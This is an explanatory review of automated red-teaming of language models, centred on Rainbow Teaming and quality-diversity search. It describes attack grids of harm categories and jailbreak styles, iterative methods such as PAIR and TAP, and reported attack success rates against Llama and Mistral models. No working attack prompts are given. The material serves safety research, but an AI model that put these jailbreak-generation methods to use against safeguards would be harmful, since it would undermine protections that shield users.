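# Rainbow Teaming and its successors: quality-diversity search for automated red-teaming of language models

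## Automated red-teaming and quality-diversity search

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful or wrong output. Testers collect the inputs that succeed so that developers can fix the model before outsiders find the same weaknesses. People first wrote these attacks by hand. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models to write them, which produces far more attacks for less money, but the attacks are often similar.

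*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) fills a grid with attack prompts, one for each combination of a kind of harm and a style of attack, instead of looking for the single most effective prompt. The grid comes from quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary algorithms older than today's chatbots.

### From human testers to attacking models

A language model accepts almost any text as input, and *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) argues that nobody can predict its specific outputs. Finding harmful ones therefore requires trying inputs on the model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this with human testers, and releases the resulting 38,961 attacks for others to study.

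In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind automated red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote test questions, the model under test (the target) answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Of the half a million questions the team generated by simply prompting the attacking model for a list, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

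They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more when the classifier was more confident that a reply was offensive. In one of the most aggressive settings, over 40% of the questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept generating one kind of hypothetical question that worked. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored some variety but lowered the success rate.

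Two methods from 2023 instead searched for a way to reach one stated goal. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which starts from a written description of some forbidden content. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge model decides whether the response is harmful. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, response and verdict and tries again. PAIR stops at the first success. In the main experiments, it ran 30 such conversations in parallel with at most three attempts in each, so it could use up to 90 queries per goal.

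*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) added branching and pruning. Its method, TAP, generates several variations at each step, drops the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and carries only the highest-scoring prompts into the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP reached 90% of the goals, compared with 60% for the best earlier method. Most of the gain seems to come from branching, since success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% without it. These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, but the algorithm is still in use, for instance as the base method in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026).

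PAIR and TAP work well, but someone has to write every goal first, so, as Samvelyan and colleagues point out, human effort grows in proportion to the number of prompts wanted. Because the search ends at the first success, a developer learns that a goal is reachable but very little about how many different ways there are to reach it.

### Why rewarding success alone produces repetition

The "invisible" result came from the training objective, not from chance in one training run. Suppose an attacker chooses prompts x from a distribution π, and training maximises the average reward, E[R(x)]. If one prompt succeeds 90% of the time and another 89%, the best distribution puts all its weight on the first. If both succeed equally often, splitting the weight between them gives the same average reward as putting it all on one. The objective gives no extra reward for including the second prompt, so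 training reinforces whichever one it finds first.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) give essentially this explanation in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. They add a reward for novelty, which falls as a new prompt shares more words or meaning with earlier ones. On a text-continuation task with the small model GPT-2 as target, this produced about as many toxic responses as ordinary reinforcement learning, from clearly more varied prompts. Making the attacker's choices more random helped much less, because a few dissimilar prompts can still miss most of the prompts that would work.

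More recent experiments follow the narrowing as it happens. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker whose only reward was a success flag, while also training the target to refuse the attacks that had worked. Over three runs, the spread of attacks written for the same harmful request shrank to between 61% and 63% of its starting value, even as success went up. (Spread here is the average distance between numerical representations of the attacks' meaning.)

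Attacks become less varied even when the target isn't trained, so the narrowing can't be fully explained by the target learning to refuse more attacks and leaving fewer kinds that work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a companion study by Tava, compared a fixed target with an adapting one. After 12 rounds of attacker training, the spread of attacks had fallen to about 50% of its original value with the fixed target and 89% with the adapting one. By round 24, both were a little above 50%, and a single four-word opening began at least 80% of the attacks in both conditions. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, so the attacker was dropping approaches that worked. Each condition had only one run, and Tava does not claim to have isolated a single cause.

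How much this matters depends on what the attacks are for. A thousand versions of one trick reveal only one fault, so they are of little use for diagnosing the others. If the attacks are used for safety training, the target model gets a thousand examples of refusing that trick and perhaps none of refusing others. Samvelyan and colleagues give both reasons for wanting variety.

One fix is to reward variety, as Hong and colleagues did, but this reward can be hard to balance against attack success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity term slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack goal used in training, but raised success on unfamiliar goals and made successful attacks more varied. Training collapsed entirely under some settings, including those that had worked best without the term. The alternative is to change what the search keeps.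 *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) distinguishes methods that keep prompts or a trained attacker from quality-diversity methods, which keep an archive of attacks.

### Quality-diversity search

Ordinary optimisation looks for one best solution. Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind, and the definition needs three ingredients:

- a solution space X, which for red-teaming is the set of all possible prompts
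- a fitness function f, which gives each solution x a number for how good it is
- a descriptor function d, which says what kind of solution x is by assigning it a point z in a feature space Z

For every z, the aim is to find

x*(z) = argmax f(x), over all x with d(x) = z.

The function f ranks solutions of the same kind, and d determines which kind each solution is. Because solutions compete only with others of the same kind, quality-diversity search doesn't need the weight that a combined reward uses to trade off novelty against success.

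The version that matters for Rainbow Teaming is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. One of their examples is robot design: instead of the fastest robot overall, a designer might want the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. MAP-Elites cuts each such feature into intervals or categories, which turns the feature space into a grid. The grid with its contents is the archive, each combination of feature values is a cell, and the solution that currently holds a cell is its elite. The algorithm then runs as follows:

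1. Seed the archive. Generate some random solutions, measure the fitness and descriptor of each, and put each in the cell it belongs to. If several land in one cell, keep the fittest.
2. Sample a parent. Pick one of the filled cells at random and take its elite.
3. Mutate it, which means making a randomly altered copy.
4. Evaluate the copy's fitness and descriptor.
5. Place the copy in the cell that its descriptor indicates, if that cell is empty.
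6. If the cell already has an elite, replace it only if the copy has higher fitness. Otherwise discard the copy.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the time or computing budget runs out.

In a small example with invented numbers, two kinds of harm (fraud and violence) and two attack styles (role play and misspellings) make four cells. A prompt's fitness is the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the target's response is unsafe. The seeds are prompt A, with fitness 0.30, and prompt B, with fitness 0.50.

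| After | Fraud, role play | Fraud, misspellings | Violence, role play | Violence, misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | A, 0.30 | empty | empty | B, 0.50 |
| Iteration 1 | A, 0.30 | C, 0.20 | empty | B, 0.50 |
| Iteration 2 | A, 0.30 | D, 0.60 | empty | B, 0.50 |
| Iteration 3 | A, 0.30 | D, 0.60 | empty | B, 0.50 |

In iteration 1, the search samples A and mutates it into C, a fraud prompt with misspellings. C scores only 0.20, less than either seed, but its cell is empty, so the search adds it. In iteration 2, the search samples B and mutates it into D, which falls in the same cell as C, scores 0.60 and replaces C. In iteration 3, the search samples D and mutates it into E, a violence prompt with misspellings that scores 0.45. This is well above A's score, but E falls in the same cell as B, which scores 0.50, so the search discards E.

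A search that kept the two fittest prompts regardless of kind would now hold D and B, both of which use misspellings. MAP-Elites still has A, the weak role-play prompt, and may improve it later.

The example also shows why one shared archive can beat four separate searches. D, the best fraud prompt so far, descends from a violence prompt. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching and cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Samvelyan and colleagues expect the same for attacks, since a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

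The method has limits that carry over to red-teaming. A cell can stay empty because no solution of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one, and the archive alone doesn't show which. The archive also preserves variety only along the features the user chose as axes, so two prompts in different cells may be nearly identical in every other respect.

### Mutators, judges and attack success rate

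Random alteration works for robots but not for prompts, because changing letters or words at random mostly produces nonsense. Rainbow Teaming and its relatives therefore use a language model, called the mutator, to rewrite an existing prompt into a candidate. The target model responds to the candidate, and a judge rates how harmful the response is or picks the more harmful of two responses.

The main metric is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested prompts whose responses an evaluator marks as unsafe. For Rainbow Teaming, these are the prompts in the final archive. In the example above, if an evaluator marks the responses to B and D as unsafe, but not the response to A, the ASR is two out of three, or 67%. The empty cell does not lower the ASR, so later papers also report how much of the grid a method fills.

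ASR figures from different methods are often not comparable. The 88% that Chao and colleagues report for PAIR against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, is the share of goals for which at least one of up to 90 attempts worked. The 40% from Perez and colleagues is a share of individual questions. An archive's ASR is a share of prompts that have already survived a long selection process. None of these figures measures variety, so an attacker that repeats one reliable trick a thousand times can score 99%.

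The choice of evaluator matters too. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. The judges missed between 7% (GPT-4) and 74% (a small fine-tuned classifier) of the real jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a Meta safety classifier used in much of the later work, missed 47% but wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless cases.

### Two precursors

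Two earlier projects had combined most of these components for other purposes. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, applied MAP-Elites to creative writing. Their system, QDAIF, archives opinion pieces, stories and poems written by a language model, sorted by features such as genre or whether the ending is happy or tragic. A language model both writes the variations and evaluates them. The system scores quality by asking the model a yes-or-no question about the text and taking the log-probability of the answer, except for the poems, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10.

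Across a grid of five poetic genres and five tones, the ratings of the best poems in each cell totalled 130 for QDAIF and 76 for poems generated independently. In the story and opinion tasks, a search for quality alone did not significantly outperform sampling from a fixed prompt. On a combined measure of quality and variety based on human ratings, QDAIF scored only slightly higher than the fixed prompt (0.772 against 0.767), and readers rated the fixed prompt's individual texts slightly higher. Bradley and colleagues also suspected that the search was exploiting its evaluator, because agreement with human ratings dropped among the highest-scoring texts. The same problem could affect any method that selects against an automatic score thousands of times.

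The other precursor, *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, January 2024), tested TiZero, a system that had learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of training. Its method, MADRID, searches for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and adds a further axis for 51 reference players, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. It mutates a position by nudging the players and the ball by random amounts.

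Fitness in MADRID is an estimate of regret, or how much better a reference player R does from a given position than the target T does:

regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

V(A, B) is 1 if A scores against B, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does. MADRID averages the regret over four repetitions because the game is partly random. In around 90% of the positions it found, a nominally weaker player outperformed TiZero. Some of TiZero's failures were basic, such as passing to players who were clearly offside and shooting into its own goal. A comparison search used the same kind of archive but generated new positions from scratch instead of mutating old ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind.

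Rainbow Teaming followed in February 2024 with the same lead author, who names MADRID as its direct inspiration. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), covers the two in successive chapters, testing the robustness of game-playing agents and then of language models. Rainbow Teaming borrows MADRID's use of a MAP-Elites archive to map the failures of an already trained model. Like QDAIF, it uses language models to rewrite and evaluate text, but it archives prompts that make a target model misbehave, whereas QDAIF archives the model's own answers.

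Rainbow Teaming uses pairwise comparisons instead of scores to decide which prompts enter the archive. A judge compares the target's responses to the new prompt and to the cell's current elite, and the cell keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful response. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that language models agree with people more often on such comparisons than on single grades. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt cannot score higher.

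## How Rainbow Teaming works and what it found

Rainbow Teaming uses an archive like that of MAP-Elites, but it chooses the destination cell before mutation, whereas MAP-Elites determines the cell by measuring the result. The mutator then rewrites the parent prompt to fit the chosen cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran their main experiments on chat models from 2023 and the first half of 2024, so the success rates are now out of date. Researchers still use the algorithm as a reference point. For example, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts its gridless method with Rainbow Teaming and similar approaches.

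### The safety grid

The archive for the safety experiments has two axes of ten categories each, which gives 100 cells.

| Risk categories | Attack styles |
|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Slang |
| Sexual content | Technical terms |
| Criminal planning | Role play |
| Guns and illegal weapons | Authority manipulation |
| Regulated or controlled substances | Misspellings |
| Self-harm | Word play |
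| Inciting or abetting discrimination | Emotional manipulation |
| Fraud and scams | Hypotheticals |
| Cybercrime and hacking | Historical scenario |
| Terrorism | Uncommon dialects |

Six of the risk categories come from Llama Guard's list, and Samvelyan and colleagues added the other four. An axis can also be numerical, such as prompt length divided into ten intervals.

The safety search needs no existing attacks to start from. A language model writes prompts for the risk categories and then rewrites them in the various attack styles. A user who has a collection of attacks can load it instead.

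### One iteration, step by step

Each iteration begins with two random choices. One is the parent prompt, which the search draws uniformly from the archive, so a prompt that the target refuses is as likely to be chosen as the most harmful one.

The search then samples a destination cell other than the parent's, favoring cells with low fitness. A cell's fitness is the probability Llama Guard assigns to the response to its current elite prompt being unsafe. In one example from Samvelyan and colleagues, the parent is a role-play prompt about criminal planning, and the destination cell is for prompts about fraud and scams that use misspellings.

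Rainbow Teaming gives three reasons for choosing the destination cell in advance. It removes the need for an error-prone classifier to sort finished prompts into cells. It forces the mutator to work on categories it would otherwise rarely reach. And it lets the search focus on cells that don't yet hold an effective prompt.

The mutator, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, rewrites the parent once for each axis. In the example, it first changes the subject from criminal planning to fraud, then adds the misspellings to the result. The instructions for both rewrites include worked examples. All risk categories share one template, while the team wrote separate examples by hand for each attack style. The team withheld the instructions to prevent misuse.

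A filter then compares the candidate with its parent using BLEU, a machine-translation metric that scores from 0 to 1 how many word sequences two texts share. It rejects candidates that score 0.6 or higher, about 24% of them. Without the filter, more of the archived prompts succeeded, but the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells.

The filter is fairly weak. It compares a candidate only with its parent, so two children of one parent can both pass and still be nearly identical to each other. It also compares only wording, so misspelling most of the words in a prompt, or putting them into dialect, greatly lowers the BLEU score without changing the request.

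If the candidate passes, the target responds to it. If the destination cell is empty, the candidate fills it without a comparison, even if the response is harmless. Otherwise the judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares the new response with the one the target gave to the elite when the elite entered the archive. The judge receives only the two responses, not the prompts. It is instructed to consider a response worse if it contains step-by-step help with a crime, incitement or abusive language, and better if it contains a refusal, an explanation of the harm or ethical alternatives.

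Language models can favour a response because of its position, so the judge compares the two responses four times, twice in each order, and the majority decides. If the candidate wins, it replaces the elite in the archive, along with its response and fitness.

These rules have some consequences that are easy to miss:

- The judge's instructions do not mention the cell's risk category. A response that is harmful in some unrelated way can therefore win the cell.
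- The elite defends its cell with a single stored response. A target can answer the same prompt differently on another try, so a prompt may hold a cell because of one lucky answer.
- A cell's fitness can go down. Suppose that an elite has fitness 0.9 and a candidate with fitness 0.8 wins the judge's vote. The candidate takes the cell, and the recorded fitness falls to 0.8. In MAP-Elites this can't happen, because there fitness itself decides who stays.

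### The sampling rule and its missing minus sign

Samvelyan and colleagues print the rule for drawing a destination cell z as

p(z) ∝ exp(F[z] / t)

where F[z] is the fitness of the cell's elite and t is a temperature, a number that controls how strong the preference is. A comment beside the formula describes it as a bias towards cells of low fitness. With a positive temperature, the formula does the opposite. The exponential grows with F[z], so the cells that already hold the best attacks become the most likely destinations. The safety experiments used t = 0.1. At that setting, a cell with fitness 0.9 is exp(7), or about 1,100, times as likely as a cell with fitness 0.2.

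The formula is almost certainly missing a minus sign. The main text also describes a preference for low fitness, and one of the three reasons for choosing cells in advance depends on that preference. The results also support this reading. Under the printed rule, if one cell had fitness 0.9 and the other 99 had fitness 0, the first cell would receive about 99% of all attempts. Such a search would be unlikely to fill more than 90 of 100 cells with successful prompts. Samvelyan repeats the formula uncorrected in his thesis, along with the comment.

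*Ferret* (2025), a successor that writes several candidates per iteration and keeps the best, uses a rule that matches the description:

p(z) ∝ exp((1 − F[z]) / T)

This equals exp(1/T) × exp(−F[z]/T). The factor exp(1/T) is the same for every cell, so it cancels when the weights become probabilities, which leaves the original formula with the minus sign added.

If two cells have fitness 0.2 and 0.9, and T = 0.5, the weak cell gets a weight of exp(0.8/0.5) = exp(1.6) ≈ 4.95, and the strong cell gets exp(0.1/0.5) = exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22. The search is therefore about four times as likely to choose the weak cell. With the printed formula, it would be about four times as likely to choose the strong one.

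Temperature also has a large effect. If 99 cells have fitness 0.9 and one is stuck at 0.2, the corrected rule with T = 0.5 gives the stuck cell about 4% of the attempts, compared with 1% under uniform sampling. With T = 0.1, the value in the original experiments, it gets about 92%. Focusing on one cell this much is sensible if the search has rarely tried the cell, but wasteful if the target refuses every prompt of that kind.

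The pseudocode gives no fitness value for empty cells. Setting their fitness to zero would make them the most likely destinations, which is presumably the intention.

### What a run costs

Each iteration takes two mutator calls, one target call and four judge calls, so 2,000 iterations take 14,000 calls, each on a batch of prompts. This total excludes the Llama Guard calls that compute fitness.

In their account of costs, Samvelyan and colleagues give a batch size of 16 for most experiments, so a run produces 32,000 candidates, or an average of 320 for each of the 100 cells. If the filter removes 24% of them, around 240 per cell reach the target. The paper is inconsistent, though, because its table of settings for the safety experiments gives a batch size of 32, which would double these counts. With either batch size, the sampling rule sends more candidates to the difficult cells.

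A typical run took about two days on a cluster of A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The team had access to between 128 and 256 of them during the project and often shortened runs by distributing the work. Four of the seven model calls in each iteration go to the judge, so a model that could judge reliably in one call would reduce the total to four. The team also suggests saving the archive at earlier points in a run. Including the prompts that the search later replaced could make the final dataset about ten times larger with no extra computation.

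The number of attempts also affects how to interpret an archive's success rate. If every candidate for a cell had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 240 attempts would be 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. Real candidates are not independent, since they descend from one another, but the calculation shows that an archive could be full of successful attacks even if the target refused 99% of attempts.

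### Success rates in 2024

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, averaged over three runs. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) The 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat were not much more resistant, with success rates of at least 90% against them.

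Samvelyan and colleagues scored the archives with two evaluators, GPT-4 and Llama Guard. GPT-4 counted any unsafe response as a successful attack, while Llama Guard counted a response only if it violated the cell's own risk category. Llama Guard still gave the higher success rate for Llama 2-chat 7B, at 95%, despite its apparently stricter criterion. GPT-4's rate is more independent because GPT-4 plays no part in the search, whereas Llama Guard supplies the fitness values that help steer it.

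To check both evaluators, four of the authors labelled 100 responses without seeing the evaluators' ratings. They marked 70% as unsafe on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels in 81% of cases and Llama Guard in 78%, close to the 83% agreement among the humans. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, since two raters who each marked 70% of the responses as unsafe at random would agree 58% of the time. The check supports using GPT-4 and Llama Guard as rough substitutes for human raters, but small differences between success rates shouldn't carry much weight.

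In the main experiments, the target model received each prompt without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The team also tested Llama 2-chat 7B with two system prompts. One contained only an instruction to be helpful. The other was Meta's original Llama 2 system prompt, which emphasizes safety. Meta later dropped it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

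| System prompt | Success rate, GPT-4 | Success rate, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Helpful | 82% | 93% |
| Original, stressing safety | 51% | 74% |

A one-paragraph system prompt protected the model far more than a tenfold increase in size did. The headline figure of 92% comes from the least protected setting, which had no system prompt, whereas many deployed chatbots have one.

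The table also shows that the gap between the two evaluators widens as the target becomes harder to attack, from 3 percentage points without a system prompt to 23 with the safety prompt. The sampling rule may be one reason. If Llama Guard wrongly rates a response as unsafe, the cell's fitness rises and the search mostly stops targeting that cell, so the error stays in the archive. Such errors would matter more against a resistant target, where real successes are rarer. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

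Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity experiment is a clearer example of a search whose results score higher with its automatic evaluator than with people. The grid combined ten tactics from MITRE's catalogue of cyberattacks with ten ranges of prompt length, and the search ran for only 200 iterations. The judge followed the procedure of CyberSecEval, a security benchmark in which two language models decide whether a response is malicious. The final automatic evaluation also used CyberSecEval.

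It marked 100% of the prompts as successful on all four targets. Human experts, who checked one run, put the rates lower:

| Target | CyberSecEval | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

The gap is largest for Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B, the two models that served as judges. They may have been poor at recognising when their own responses were harmless. They were also the two largest targets, so the experiment can't show whether self-judging or model size explains the gap. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better evaluation for cybersecurity.

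### Does the archive help?

Rainbow Teaming makes hundreds of attempts per cell, so a high success rate might come from the number of attempts alone. The paper tests this with two baselines, both run against Llama 2-chat 7B.

The No Stepping Stones baseline generates new prompts without using the stored ones. For each attempt, the mutator writes a new prompt for the risk category, then rewrites it in the attack style. Samvelyan explains in his thesis that everything else stays the same, so the baseline still makes many attempts at each cell and keeps the best one, but it can't improve a prompt from an earlier attempt.

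Same Cell Mutations does have inheritance, but a parent's descendants never leave its cell. The search becomes 100 separate searches, one for each combination of risk and style, with no goal switching between categories. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate such switching with a family tree in which one plain question leads to prompts about both criminal planning and controlled substances, each in several styles.

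Rainbow Teaming achieved a higher success rate than either baseline. Its advantage over No Stepping Stones is fairly clean evidence that building on earlier prompts helps, and a similar baseline also did worse in a separate question-answering experiment.

Same Cell Mutations is harder to interpret because it may change two things at once. The full method chooses parents uniformly and favours weak cells as destinations. If the baseline also chooses parents uniformly but always uses the parent's own cell as the destination, it loses that preference and spends as many attempts on cells it has already solved as on difficult ones. Part of Rainbow Teaming's advantage could therefore come from concentrating attempts on weak cells, and not from moving prompts between categories. A baseline that stayed within cells but favoured the weak ones would separate the two effects.

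### Specific behaviours: the comparison with PAIR

When the search targets a broad category such as fraud, any sufficiently harmful response counts as a success. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 specific harmful behaviours, is a stricter test because an attack counts only if the target does the particular thing described.

Samvelyan and colleagues kept the ten attack styles and generated 1,000 prompts, spread evenly over the 100 behaviours. They compared these prompts with those from PAIR, which repeatedly refines an attack on a single goal. One set of PAIR results came from the benchmark's creators. For the other, the team ran PAIR with Rainbow Teaming's mutator as the attacker, which produced 2,000 prompts. The target appears to have been Llama 2-chat 7B. It answered each prompt four times, and a prompt counted as successful if a classifier marked any of the responses as harmful.

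| | PAIR, benchmark's results | PAIR with Rainbow Teaming's mutator | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench classifier | 4 behaviours | 1 jailbreak, 1 behaviour | 8 jailbreaks, 7 behaviours |
| Llama Guard | not given | 14 jailbreaks, 11 behaviours | 66 jailbreaks, 41 behaviours |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | not given | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming comes out ahead in every row of the table, but how well it succeeded is much less certain. It reached 41% of the behaviours according to Llama Guard and 7% according to the benchmark's own classifier. The two classifiers disagreed on at least 58 of the 66 prompts that Llama Guard counted as jailbreaks.

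When real jailbreaks are this rare, false alarms can make up a large part of the total flagged. Llama Guard flagged only 14 of PAIR's 2,000 prompts, which suggests that it rarely raises false alarms on ordinary failed attacks. But Rainbow Teaming selects over many rounds for responses that a language model classifies as harmful, and Llama Guard may flag some of these even though they don't carry out the behaviour.

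The two methods probably also made very different numbers of attempts. The 2,000 PAIR prompts are everything PAIR generated, 20 for each behaviour. The 1,000 Rainbow Teaming prompts are those kept from a search with a batch size of 64. If that search ran for 2,000 iterations like the main experiments, it generated 128,000 candidates, or 1,280 for each behaviour. The comparison shows that Rainbow Teaming can find more jailbreaks than PAIR when it has far more attempts, but not which method would find more with the same number.

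Even on the more generous count, only 66 of 1,000 prompts succeeded (under 7%), while the archives in the main experiment had success rates above 90%. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the main reason for the gap is most likely that broad categories give the search more freedom. A search can usually find something unsafe in a category like fraud, but getting the target to do one particular thing is much harder.

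### Limitations

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended search is less likely than simpler methods to produce a prompt for a specific purpose, such as a fake news article about a named public figure. They also list the heavy computing requirements as a limitation, but say that both limitations make the method less attractive to people who want to misuse it. This argument is more convincing for the lack of direction than for the computing requirements, which matter less as computing gets cheaper.

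Because of concern about misuse, the team released neither code nor data with the paper and withheld the mutation instructions. This also made the work harder to reproduce, although the team now offers an archive for download on its project page. Later comparisons with "Rainbow Teaming" may therefore use a reconstruction. *Ferret*, for example, runs the method with Mistral 7B, a tenth the size of the original Llama 2 70B, as both mutator and judge. A low baseline score may then reflect the weaker model more than the algorithm.

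Rainbow Teaming evolves its attacks against a fixed target model, a limitation the paper does not list. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that Rainbow Teaming and two of its successors, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming and RainbowPlus, optimise only the attacking side.

Two further limitations come from the grid. The archive can't hold more prompts than it has cells, so a run of the safety experiment ends with at most 100, even if the search found several good attacks for the same cell. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest adding categories or storing more than one prompt per cell. The axes are also fixed before the search begins. If a target has a weakness that no listed risk or style describes, nothing directs the search toward it, and the search may discard a prompt that reveals it when another prompt is chosen for the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues leave automatic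 discovery of features and categories to future work.

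## How the grid is defined and how prompts are placed in it

A search like Rainbow Teaming needs a set of categories before it can start, and these determine which attacks the search treats as different. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a new list for each use of the method. For trivia questions that the target model answers wrongly, the axes are ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten length ranges between 24 and 96 characters.

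Length is an easy axis to measure because a program can count characters. Deciding whether a prompt is about fraud or hacking, or whether it counts as role play, takes judgement. Rainbow Teaming avoids that judgement by choosing the cell first and never checking whether the resulting prompt fits it. Some later systems do check, and their results suggest that unchecked labels can often be wrong.

### What counts as a different attack

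In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) combine the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3 with 11 attack styles to make a grid of 154 cells. One of the risk categories, non-violent crimes, includes fraud, drug offences, illegal weapons and hacking. Rainbow Teaming's safety grid has a separate category for each of these, and with ten styles each they take up 40 of its 100 cells. If the prompts in those 40 cells kept their styles, they would fall into only 10 cells of the newer grid, so the same attacks would fill 40% of one grid and about 6% of the other.

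The newer grid also has categories that the older one lacks, such as privacy, defamation and false information about elections. Neither list is obviously better. The share of cells a method fills is hard to interpret, though, unless every method compared uses the same grid. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles could change their scores, and leave a systematic test to future work.

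Ten of their 11 styles come from Rainbow Teaming, and the other is a plain request with no disguise. The addition matters because Rainbow Teaming's grid has no style label that fits a plain request, so a plain request is mislabeled in any cell.

Other prompts fit several cells at once because, as Samvelyan and colleagues note, the categories are not mutually exclusive. A prompt about terrorism is usually about violence too, and a role-play prompt can use slang. When the search rewrites a role-play prompt to add misspellings, the role play may well remain, but the archive records only misspellings as the new prompt's style.

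### Choosing the cell first

Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before generating a prompt, partly to counter the mutator's bias and to concentrate on weak cells. These are good reasons to request a particular kind of prompt, but the search can still check the result, for example by requesting a fraud prompt and then testing whether the output is one. The only reason not to check is that the classifier may be wrong, but the mutator also sometimes produces prompts that don't fit the requested cell.

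If nothing checks that a prompt matches its assigned category, a hacking prompt can enter a fraud cell and stay there, because the judge doesn't consider the category. This undercuts the argument about the mutator's bias. In an ordinary MAP-Elites archive, if the mutator kept producing hacking prompts, the fraud cells would stay empty and a developer could see the gap. When labels are chosen in advance, hacking prompts fill those cells, so the developer can't see that fraud prompts are missing.

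The original experiments show little sign of this problem on the risk axis. The 95% attack success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B, measured with Llama Guard, counted only responses that violated the cell's own category, so the 70B mutator apparently kept to the requested topic most of the time. The paper has no similar check for attack styles.

### Ferret's category filter

*Ferret* ran Rainbow Teaming with its smaller mutator, Mistral 7B, on a grid of 11 risk categories and the original ten styles. One version had no check on the category. The other added a filter, which works as follows:

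1. The mutator rewrites the parent prompt for the destination's risk category and attack style, as before.
2. Llama Guard 2 classifies the new prompt by risk category.
3. If this is not the destination's category, the search discards the prompt.

The filter doesn't check the style. It also doesn't move a mismatched prompt to the cell where it belongs, as MAP-Elites would, so a good hacking prompt written for a fraud cell is lost.

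Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 scored the resulting archives, and again only the Llama Guard score required the right risk category. The two target models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Target | Version | Llama Guard 2 (right category) | GPT-4 (any harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | No filter | 49% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 7B | Filter | 89% | 81% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | No filter | 60% | 90% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Filter | 92% | 80% |

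Without the filter, 92% of the prompts in the archive for Llama 2-chat 7B succeed when GPT-4 classifies responses as safe or unsafe, but only 49% succeed when Llama Guard 2 checks for a violation of the cell's category. The grid has 110 cells, so these rates correspond to 101 and 54 prompts. At least 47 prompts therefore drew a response that GPT-4 classified as unsafe but Llama Guard 2 did not classify as a violation of the cell's category. Of the ten prompts for violent crimes, nine succeeded according to GPT-4 and none according to Llama Guard 2.

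With the filter, Llama Guard 2's count rises from 54 to 98, as expected if the filter removes misfits. GPT-4's count falls from 101 to 89, perhaps partly because the filter rules out easy successes. Without it, the search can fill any cell with whatever harm the target produces most readily, even if it is the wrong kind for that cell. The filtered search also gets fewer usable attempts, because this version writes only one candidate per iteration, so each rejection wastes an iteration.

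The two evaluators also seem to apply different standards of harm. Two categories, sexual content and specialized advice (medical, legal or financial), account for eight of the net 12 successes lost under GPT-4. For specialized advice, successes fall from seven of ten to two under GPT-4 but rise from five to ten under Llama Guard 2. The filter probably produced prompts about medicine or money, but GPT-4 didn't classify most of the answers as unsafe.

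The filtered 89% is probably somewhat too high. Llama Guard 2 does both the filtering and the scoring, so a prompt that exploits one of its blind spots can pass both. The team also reports Llama Guard 2's highest figure from any iteration of the run, along with GPT-4's figure from that same iteration.

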